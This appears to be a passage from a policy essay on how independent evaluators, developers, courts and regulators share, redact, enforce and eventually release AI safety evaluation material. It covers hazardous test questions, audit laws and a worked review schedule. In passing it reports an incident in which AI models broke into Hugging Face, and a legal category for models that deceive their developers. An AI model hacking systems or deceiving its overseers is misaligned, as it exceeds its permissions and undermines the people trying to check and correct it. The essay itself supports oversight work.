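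AI evaluators could easily copy the signed statement. Everyone who puts their name to a test result could declare whether they saw the transcripts or only a summary from the developer. It is harder to settle what the developer must show and what the evaluator may then publish, because each side often has a good reason to refuse the other's request.

### A developer's secrets

A developer takes risks when it gives an evaluator access to its systems. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that someone with access to log-probabilities, a model's numerical estimates of which word comes next, may be able to work out details of the model's size and design. An evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A malicious employee of the evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with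 a cyberattack.

The evaluator's best argument is that a developer can largely determine what evaluators find by controlling what they see. Evaluators who can only send questions to a model may miss a dangerous ability or misread the reason for a low score. Short testing periods can also limit what they find. Apollo Research and the British government's institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

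Much of this conflict disappears if evaluators can read sensitive material without taking it away. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend that evaluators work in the developer's offices, with access like that of an employee doing similar work. The developer can supply the computers, log what the evaluators open and screen any notes they take out. US patent cases already use a strict version of this. One side puts its source code on a secured computer at its lawyers' offices, where the other side's experts can read it but nobody may take a copy out.

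What evaluators remember is harder to contain. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised, and a contract could similarly stop evaluators from joining a developer's competitors. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator under such a restriction might be less of a risk than the developer's own staff, who may be free to join a rival immediately. Evaluation organisations also have to protect confidential information internally. METR (2026) assigns information to six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted even within the organisation.

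On-site access is limited if the developer still decides what evaluators can use. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in 2026, they could not query the model involved. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, but how useful that is will depend on the detailed terms.

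A regulator may be able to demand access that a private evaluator has to negotiate. In April 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission inspect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computers that run them, with every level of access the developer's employees have. The EU's AI Act mentions source code but does not spell out the rest, and the institute expects the added detail to prevent long legal battles over access.

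Surgisphere objected to transferring its data, so the reviewers could have tested that excuse by offering to inspect the data on site. The company might have refused this too, but its explanation would have been weaker.

### A score the developer cannot check

Suppose the developer rejects the non-profit's conclusion that the developer's model may be able to help a novice. The conclusion could delay a profitable release, and the developer cannot see the test questions. It reasonably suspects that the test is faulty. In a 2025 report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum observes that rerunning a test often reveals mistakes in procedure, biased scoring or surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompts. It adds that outside evaluators' methods vary in quality.

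But the non-profit cannot hand over the answer keys without spoiling the test for the developer's next model. The developer would also read them selectively. Almost any large test contains some errors, and a company that wants its model to look harmless has no reason to mention the errors that made the score too low.

The two sides can settle part of the dispute without the keys. SecureBio reports which tools and settings it used, which model configurations it could access and for how long. A developer can check those details against its own records and may well find a mistake, such as a missing tool or the wrong model version. SecureBio publishes corrections when it discovers errors.

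If the developer still suspects the answer keys, it can propose an independent expert, who should report all errors, whether they raised or lowered the score. To keep the cost down, the non-profit could first check whether the objection, if right, would change the conclusion. The expert would have to reject 37 answers marked correct to bring the regular score below the 60% threshold, but only three to bring the holdout score below it. The appeal therefore matters most for the holdout questions, which the non-profit least wants to show anyone. At the biologist's pace, the expert could read all 40 holdout keys in about 13 hours at the non-profit's office, and the developer would learn only the number of wrong keys and the corrected score.

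### Warning the public

Telling the public about a serious danger found in testing can help people protect themselves, let other developers check their own models, and put pressure on a slow company to act. But a warning about an unfixed weakness also reaches attackers, who may be able to use it before anyone can defend against it. ISED favours openness to build trust and make evaluations easier to compare, but makes an exception for findings that would help an attacker. In its account of a discussion among government testing institutes, the UK AI Security Institute lists what evaluators should and should not share as an open question.

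The non-profit should ask who could act on each part of the warning. If the model can help with a dangerous procedure, officials and customers may need to know that the danger exists, how serious it is and whether a fix is available, but hardly any of them need the prompt that exposed it. If even a vague mention would help an attacker, the warning may have to wait until the problem is fixed, as in the data availability statement.

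Waiting is easier to defend if the non-profit can warn someone other than the developer. Charnock and colleagues suggest taking serious concerns to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if those fail. The contract has to permit these warnings. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude entirely under non-disclosure agreements, and later said that the work should not count as an audit or as meaningful oversight. An evaluator that signs such an agreement without an exception for serious danger may be unable to report its most important result to anyone who could act on it.

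### Documents that a court can demand

Even a developer that fully trusts its evaluator may worry that a court will order the disclosure of what it shares. Charnock and colleagues give the example of Capital One, an American bank that a federal court ordered to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. If an AI developer is frank with an evaluator about its model's problems, what it says could be used against it in a lawsuit. As long as assessments are voluntary, a company that avoids them runs less of this risk than one that cooperates, so careful companies might share less or refuse to take part.

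The opposing argument is that people harmed by a model should be able to find out what its developer knew. A blanket exemption for documents shown to evaluators would go too far, because a company could then keep embarrassing evidence from courts by commissioning an evaluation.

A non-disclosure agreement does not override a court order, but the contract can specify what each side will do if one is issued. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator notify the developer unless the law forbids it, and seek a protective order or confidential treatment where possible. A protective order limits who may see the material and what they may do with it.

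As another precaution, evaluators can leave sensitive notes with a lawyer or in escrow, where a third party holds them under agreed conditions. This is better than leaving the only copy with the developer, whose permission a later checker would need to find out what the evaluator saw. Destroying the notes would make checking impossible.

The non-profit needs the same protection for its own files. A developer that sued it over a damaging report might demand the answer keys as evidence, and so obtain what the data access committee had refused to give it. The non-profit should ask the court to let only independent experts read the keys, and should tell its custodian to do the same.

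### How three sets of terms compare

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside testers, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* quotes the standard's requirement for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is testing. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it applies the standard by choosing its own methods, refusing funding that depends on the results, and telling readers who, if anyone, paid.

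For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with it which non-public information could be made public, and then wrote a public report about all four.

Charnock and colleagues propose stronger terms for future assessments inside companies:

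| | SecureBio, applying AEF-1 | METR's Frontier Risk Report | Charnock and colleagues' proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can stay out of the public report | Hazardous information and protected intellectual property | Any non-public information about the company, if it asks | Sensitive information, narrowly defined |
| Who controls the text | SecureBio | METR | The evaluator |
| What the developer sees first | The report, so that it can identify confidential information | A draft one week before publication, for notice only | The report |
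| What readers learn about redactions | Whether they materially affect the conclusions | Whether METR thought them highly relevant to the conclusions | Whether they are material to the conclusions |
| Whether the developer can withdraw | Not stated | Yes, silently, until it approves the use of its information | Possible under an exit clause |

All three try to protect secrets without letting the developer choose the findings. The first protection is to limit the grounds for redaction. SecureBio will remove a trade secret, but it won't remove a result because it embarrasses the developer. METR's terms were much looser, allowing the removal of any non-public information. That covers many of the facts a reader would most want to see, including embarrassing ones from a company's internal records.

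Editorial control means that the evaluator decides what the evidence shows and how to word it. The developer can correct factual errors or publish a reply, but it cannot rewrite the conclusion. METR's participants had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier agreements. But Anthropic could later edit METR's summary for the Claude Mythos 5.2 report, subject to METR's final approval. When the results can be public, SecureBio publishes its own report or statement beside the developer's, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's selection.

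Readers also need to know whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion, and only someone who has seen both versions can tell them. METR states at the top of its report that it has noted every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This is useful, but METR acknowledges that the judgement is subjective and that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text. An evaluator could make such a statement easier to check by counting the redactions and giving a reason for each, much as SB 53 requires developers to justify theirs. A second outsider could then compare the two versions.

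The right to withdraw silently can defeat these protections, because a company that may not delete an unfavourable paragraph could instead remove itself from the report. If a fifth company had joined METR's exercise and left after a bad result, readers would have seen a report about four companies and had no reason to suspect that another had withdrawn. METR says it offered this option because it depends on good relations with the companies, and that for the same reason it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR is funded by donations, but companies give it model access and free use of their models, so it has something to lose in a dispute with them.

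Charnock and colleagues list an exit clause as one way to reassure developers, though such a clause is hard to reconcile with their demand for a narrow right to redact. A fairer clause would let a company leave, but the evaluator would announce at the start which companies are taking part and later report which ones left and when.

They also distinguish four levels of public disclosure:

1. No information about the review.
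2. A statement that it took place.
3. A summary report.
4. A detailed report.

The second level can be worse than the first, because readers may assume that a company passed any review it announces. A summary is enough for readers who trust the evaluator, but those who want to judge the evidence need the fourth level. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, covering the scope, the evidence, the uncertainties and any recommendations the developer has not yet addressed. That pace suits a team working continuously inside a company. The non-profit runs a single test, so it could publish one detailed report and update it if the developer fixes something.

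### What the developers want

The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 report gives the companies' view of outside assessments. The Forum wants assessors to show that they can keep information confidential before they receive any, and then to receive only the minimum necessary, with particular protection for training data and model weights. The Forum also warns that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biology, and that repeating a whole evaluation is expensive and sometimes can't be done without exposing sensitive techniques.

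Most of these concerns are compatible with the terms above. A developer can reasonably require a locked room, a background check and a qualified biologist, none of which gives it control over the report. The Forum lists independence of judgement among the features of a good assessment, but not among the key elements, which are rigour, expertise, appropriate access and security. An assessment could have all four while the developer kept the right to approve the text.

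The main disagreement is over whether the evaluator must justify a request or the developer must justify a refusal. Under the Forum's principle, an evaluator gets a document if it is necessary. Charnock and colleagues would give the evaluator any relevant information it asks for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which the developer must share. Their rule is better for finding unexpected problems, because an evaluator can't explain why it needs a document it has never heard of. It also takes more of the developer's staff time and exposes more of its secrets.

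A small evaluator could compromise with the Forum by asking for an index of the relevant documents and choosing from it. If the developer refuses to share an important one, the evaluator should report the refusal. SecureBio already tells readers when it thinks its access to a model was inadequate, so a developer that withholds too much gets a less reassuring report.

### FrontierMath and the ownership of test questions

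Even good redaction rules help little if the developer owns the test. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The next month OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only around then that OpenAI had supported the project, which many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known.

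In January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership earlier. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and had access to a large share of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them, and Epoch was preparing a holdout set to check the results independently.

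None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But the secrecy that was supposed to make the score trustworthy did not apply to OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a high score. Other researchers could not inspect the questions, and for some weeks they did not know they had reason to be suspicious. Safety could not justify the late disclosure, because FrontierMath tests mathematics and contains nothing hazardous.

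The owner of a test can also decide who else sees it. If a developer owned the non-profit's 200 questions, it could stop the non-profit from placing them with a custodian or showing them to the biologist. Surgisphere had the same kind of power over its co-authors. SecureBio says it will now disclose its funding and which of its evaluations are private, shared with collaborators or public. A similar disclosure when FrontierMath first appeared would have let readers treat o3's score with suitable caution from the start.

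The non-profit should therefore settle ownership in the same contract as access and publication, before it tests anything. The main terms might read:

> The non-profit owns the questions and answer keys, and it may disclose who paid for them and who has seen them. The developer will provide an index of relevant documents and give a reason for each one it withholds. The non-profit may report these refusals. The developer may read the draft report for ten working days and ask the non-profit to remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but not scores, limitations or criticism. If they disagree about a redaction, an independent expert whom both have approved in advance will decide within five working days. The report will give the number of redactions, the reason for each and whether any of them affects the conclusions. Either side may end the agreement early, and the non-profit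 may publish that it ended early and when. The non-profit may tell [government body] about a serious danger at any time. If a court demands confidential material, the side that receives the demand will tell the other where the law allows and ask the court to restrict who can read the material.

A developer that dislikes these terms can look for a more accommodating evaluator, so a small non-profit evaluator may have to give some of them up to get any access. If it does, its report should list the accepted terms next to the score, because readers will treat a result differently if they know the developer could have blocked its publication.

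## Enforcing the rules and lifting restrictions

Few small non-profits can afford to sue a developer that breaks its contract with them, and a lawsuit would probably end their access to the developer's next model. Journals can enforce their data rules much more easily, because authors need journals to publish their work.

### What happens to authors who break the rules

PLOS has the most power before publication. It will not consider a manuscript if the authors withhold data for a reason it does not accept. If an accepted paper still lacks its repository links, the journal holds the paper until the authors send them. If a restriction is discovered after publication, PLOS can post a correction or an expression of concern, a public warning from the editors that a paper has unresolved problems. It can also contact the authors' institutions and funders or, in extreme cases, retract the paper.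 These later sanctions depend on someone noticing the problem. *The Lancet* retracted the Surgisphere paper 13 days after publishing it, but only after outside readers had challenged the figures.

Authors comply best with the parts of a data rule that a journal can check quickly. *Data sharing in PLOS ONE* (Federer, Belter and colleagues, 2018) examined 47,593 papers from roughly the first two years of the PLOS policy. Papers with no data availability statement became rarer over that time, but only about a fifth of the statements pointed to a repository, the method PLOS prefers. More often, authors wrote that the data were in the paper or its supplementary files, and it was unclear whether those contained everything the policy requires.

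*Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing in the medical and health sciences* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023) combined 105 studies covering more than two million papers. It estimated that 8% of papers published since 2016 declared their data public, but that only 2% had actually made them public. Many journals did not require sharing, and some patient data should stay closed, so the 2% does not measure rule-breaking. Among journals that did require sharing, compliance ranged from 0% to 100%. A reader can therefore infer very little from the existence of a rule, and whether anyone at the journal checks probably matters more.

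### Who could do the same for model reports

Model reports have no editor, but several bodies could take on part of the job.

Machine-learning conferences already enforce data-access rules for the papers they receive. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has a track for datasets and benchmarks. In the track's 2024 call for papers, the organisers expected authors to provide data that others could get without a personal request. They allowed an exception where users needed to register or train first, if the restriction served the public good and the access process was quick, open to a large section of the public, and certain to last for many years. They checked the access process and could reject a paper without review if its authors misused the exception. In 2025 they also began to require a machine-readable description of each dataset at submission.

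The non-profit could probably meet these conditions for its 130 ordinary questions if the organisers accepted contamination as a reason for withholding them. Meeting them for the 30 hazardous questions would be harder, because only vetted specialists could get access, which excludes nearly everyone. A conference can reject only what is submitted to it, so its rules don't cover a model report that a developer publishes on its own website.

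Associations of evaluators could discourage developers from shopping around for a more accommodating evaluator. If every serious evaluator insisted on the same minimum terms, a developer would gain little by looking elsewhere. The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, and Charnock and colleagues report that the forum has also set out minimum conditions for credible assessments inside companies. An association could bar a member that broke its standard from claiming to follow it, but it cannot make a developer open its files. Anthropic's chief executive called the company's promise of employee-like access unilateral, and a company can drop such a promise without anyone else's agreement.

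The non-profit can arrange some enforcement against itself. Its agreement with the custodian could let the custodian refuse to list the results until the committee's address works, and post a public notice if the non-profit later obstructs access. The notice would serve much the same purpose as an expression of concern.

### What regulators can compel

Regulators can punish developers that never submit a paper anywhere. California and the EU have laws in force, and Illinois will follow in January.

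| Law | Start | Maximum penalty | Who outside the developer routinely sees the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | Nobody |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | An independent auditor |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission's AI Office, for developers that sign the code |

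California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lets only the state's Attorney General sue under SB 53. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. These penalties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue, and bad publicity may be a bigger deterrent.

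An early test of SB 53 came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that the complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that if the commitments were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because SB 53 basically lets a company adopt a safety plan of its choice. This freedom also means that a developer that promises less would be harder to accuse of a violation.

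Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 also did not cover the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four kinds of incident that a developer must report. Three require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state could still investigate, and the Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). An attorney general can use a subpoena to demand documents that a model report leaves out, but usually needs a reason for suspicion before issuing one.

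Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right, because California has no routine way to compare a redacted report with the original. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, is more favourable to SB 53 as a first step, but also calls for California to strengthen its system for evaluating AI.

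Illinois has gone further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

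The Act's redaction rule resembles California's, and the auditor checks compliance with the section that contains it. From 2028, this outside auditor will therefore be able to report that a developer redacted something embarrassing and called it a trade secret. No other American law comes as close to providing a reviewer who can see the closed data.

The auditor still lacks some of an editor's powers. The audit is annual, so a developer may have replaced a model by the time anyone examines its report. The Act requires the auditor to judge whether the developer followed the law and its own framework, not whether its answer keys were correct. The developer chooses the auditor and sends the state only a redacted copy of the audit report. Any unredacted copy that reaches the state is exempt from freedom of information requests.

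Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national standard in practice, although only Illinois requires audits. However, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, and Congress could override these laws before the first audit.

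The EU gives a public body something like a peer reviewer's access. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) send a full model report to the AI Office, and publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The full report must contain at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are too few to reveal much. If a developer had misgraded 5% of the answers, five random samples would include a misgraded one only about 23% of the time. With some exceptions, the code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model.

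Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and it lets the Commission demand documents, test a model itself or order a developer to withdraw it. But developers normally send the report around the time they release the model, so officials have little chance to reject a weak reason for secrecy before release. The public also cannot tell how carefully the AI Office has read a report.

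### When a restriction should end

PLOS requires authors to explain a restriction but not to say when it will end. This does little harm in medicine, where a patient's records may need to stay private for life. But several of the non-profit's reasons for restricting data are temporary, and a restriction can easily outlast its reason. NIH, for example, took ten years to reopen most of the pooled genetic statistics it had closed in 2008.

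The non-profit should give each restricted component a review date and, where possible, a trigger, meaning an event that would remove the reason for secrecy. The date ensures that someone reviews the restriction even if nobody has noticed the event.

Restrictions on details of a model's weaknesses usually end when the weaknesses are fixed, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests 12 months as a fallback. Software security researchers generally allow much less time. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the company responsible 90 days to fix one. If the company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. If the company misses it, the team publishes anyway. Since 2025, the team has also announced which product is affected within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving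 technical details.

Evaluators could copy the 90-day deadline for demanding an answer, but they should not publish automatically when it passes. People can protect themselves from a faulty program by no longer using it, but the potential victims of a biological attack cannot protect themselves by avoiding an AI model. AI repairs are also less definite than software patches. A developer may block the exact prompt in the evaluator's report but leave a reworded version working. Other companies' models may share the weakness, as with the gap that Marshall and colleagues found in most of the 52 models they tested. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using the unrepaired copy. Publication should therefore wait for a retest in which the evaluator tries several variations of the prompt and none of them works.

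If the weakness is still there after 12 months, the committee should decide whom else to tell. It might tell three other developers and a government body, but not the public. The developer should be able to comment on the decision but not veto it. The committee should have to give written reasons for any further delay, or an annual review will soon become a formality.

Once the non-profit retires a test, perhaps because every new model answers nearly all the questions correctly, contamination is no longer a reason to keep the test secret. Publishing the questions and answer keys would then let anyone check the old scores. Before publishing, the non-profit should make sure its next test is different enough that developers couldn't train for it on the old one.

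It should also check again for restricted figures that readers could find by subtraction. If it publishes the model's result on each of the 130 ordinary questions, and 108 are correct, readers can subtract these from the earlier total of 132 out of 160 and learn that the model answered 24 of the 30 hazardous questions correctly. The committee may decide that this figure is safe to reveal, but it should make that decision before the results are published.

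### Why some material may never qualify

The details of a software flaw become nearly harmless once almost everyone has installed the patch, but a method for a dangerous biological procedure keeps working for as long as the underlying biology is unchanged. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that fully specified threat models for the most serious threats stay mostly private, even among trusted experts.

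Material can also become more dangerous with age, as tools improve. Scientists published the genome of the smallpox virus in the 1990s, when nobody could build such a virus from its sequence. In 2018 a Canadian team reported in PLOS ONE that it had built the related horsepox virus from DNA ordered from a company. A fixed 20-year limit would not have protected against that change.

Better defences, such as a new vaccine, could make an answer key safe to release. Publication of the same information elsewhere could also make it safe, but less reliably, because a list of 30 questions that experts chose for their danger would still show an attacker which of the many published facts to study. A review schedule should list such material as having "no expected end date". Specialists should still review it every few years, partly because the first reviewers may have been too cautious.

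### Successors and records

A restriction that lasts for decades will probably outlive the non-profit and perhaps the custodian. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' data were among the assets for sale. If the same happened to the non-profit, a developer might legally buy the answer keys. IBBIS has provided for another trusted organisation to take over its files, and evaluators should go further by naming the successor.

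The successor should sign an agreement before the test begins, and that agreement should transfer the committee's rules and any remaining money along with the files. If no qualified body will take the hazardous files, the custodian should destroy them and announce that it has done so, even though later checks would then be impossible.

The archive's public page should also list every change, with its date, the reason for it and who decided it. The list should include decisions to leave a restriction in place, because otherwise an outsider cannot tell whether the restriction was carefully reviewed or the review was forgotten.

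### A review schedule for the 200 questions

Suppose the non-profit publishes its results on 1 March 2027, having just reported the weakness to the developer. Its schedule might look like this:

| Material | First review | What would end the restriction | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakness reported to the developer | 1 June 2027 | A repair that survives a retest, plus 30 days | The committee decides on 1 March 2028 whom else to tell |
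| 130 ordinary questions and keys, 1,300 transcripts and their item-level scores | 1 March 2028, then yearly | Retirement of the test, and a check that the release reveals nothing about the hazardous questions | Approved researchers can still apply |
| 40 holdout questions and keys, 400 transcripts | Same dates | Retirement of the test, and a hazard check by the specialists | Stay private |
| Exact prompts and fine-tuning method | Same dates | The method is already widely known, or no longer works on current models | Approved researchers can still apply |
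| The developer's standing instructions | Same dates | The developer publishes them or consents | Stay private |
| 30 hazardous questions and keys, 300 transcripts and their item-level scores | 1 March 2029, then every two years | The specialists agree that they would no longer help an attacker | No expected end date |
| Human experts' individual answers | 1 March 2032 | The experts consent to release | Delete the key that links answers to names |
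| Fine-tuned copy of the model | 1 March 2032 | None, because the contract forbids release | Delete it unless a dispute is still open |

The 2032 dates come from the non-profit's promise to keep everything for at least five years. The holdout questions need a hazard check because the two specialists originally read only the 160 regular questions. Nobody had a reason to show them the holdout questions until the test was retired.

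Some events should lead to an earlier review. If an outbreak makes a restricted transcript useful to health officials, the committee should meet within days. If ordinary questions leak, the non-profit should replace them and can release the originals early. If hazardous questions leak, the custodian should tell the developer and the authorities but not publicly confirm that the leaked file is genuine, because attackers would then know it is worth reading.

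The entry for the first annual review might read:

> 1 March 2028. We have retired this test because four of the five newest models answered more than 95% of the regular questions correctly. We are releasing the 130 ordinary questions, their answer keys and the 40 holdout questions, after two specialists found nothing hazardous in the holdout set. We are still withholding the transcripts and the results for individual questions, because readers could use them to work out how the model did on the hazardous questions. Those 30 questions remain restricted, with no expected end date. The developer has repaired the weakness we reported in 2027, and our retest found no way around the repair. The committee voted 5 to 0. The next review is on 1 March 2029.
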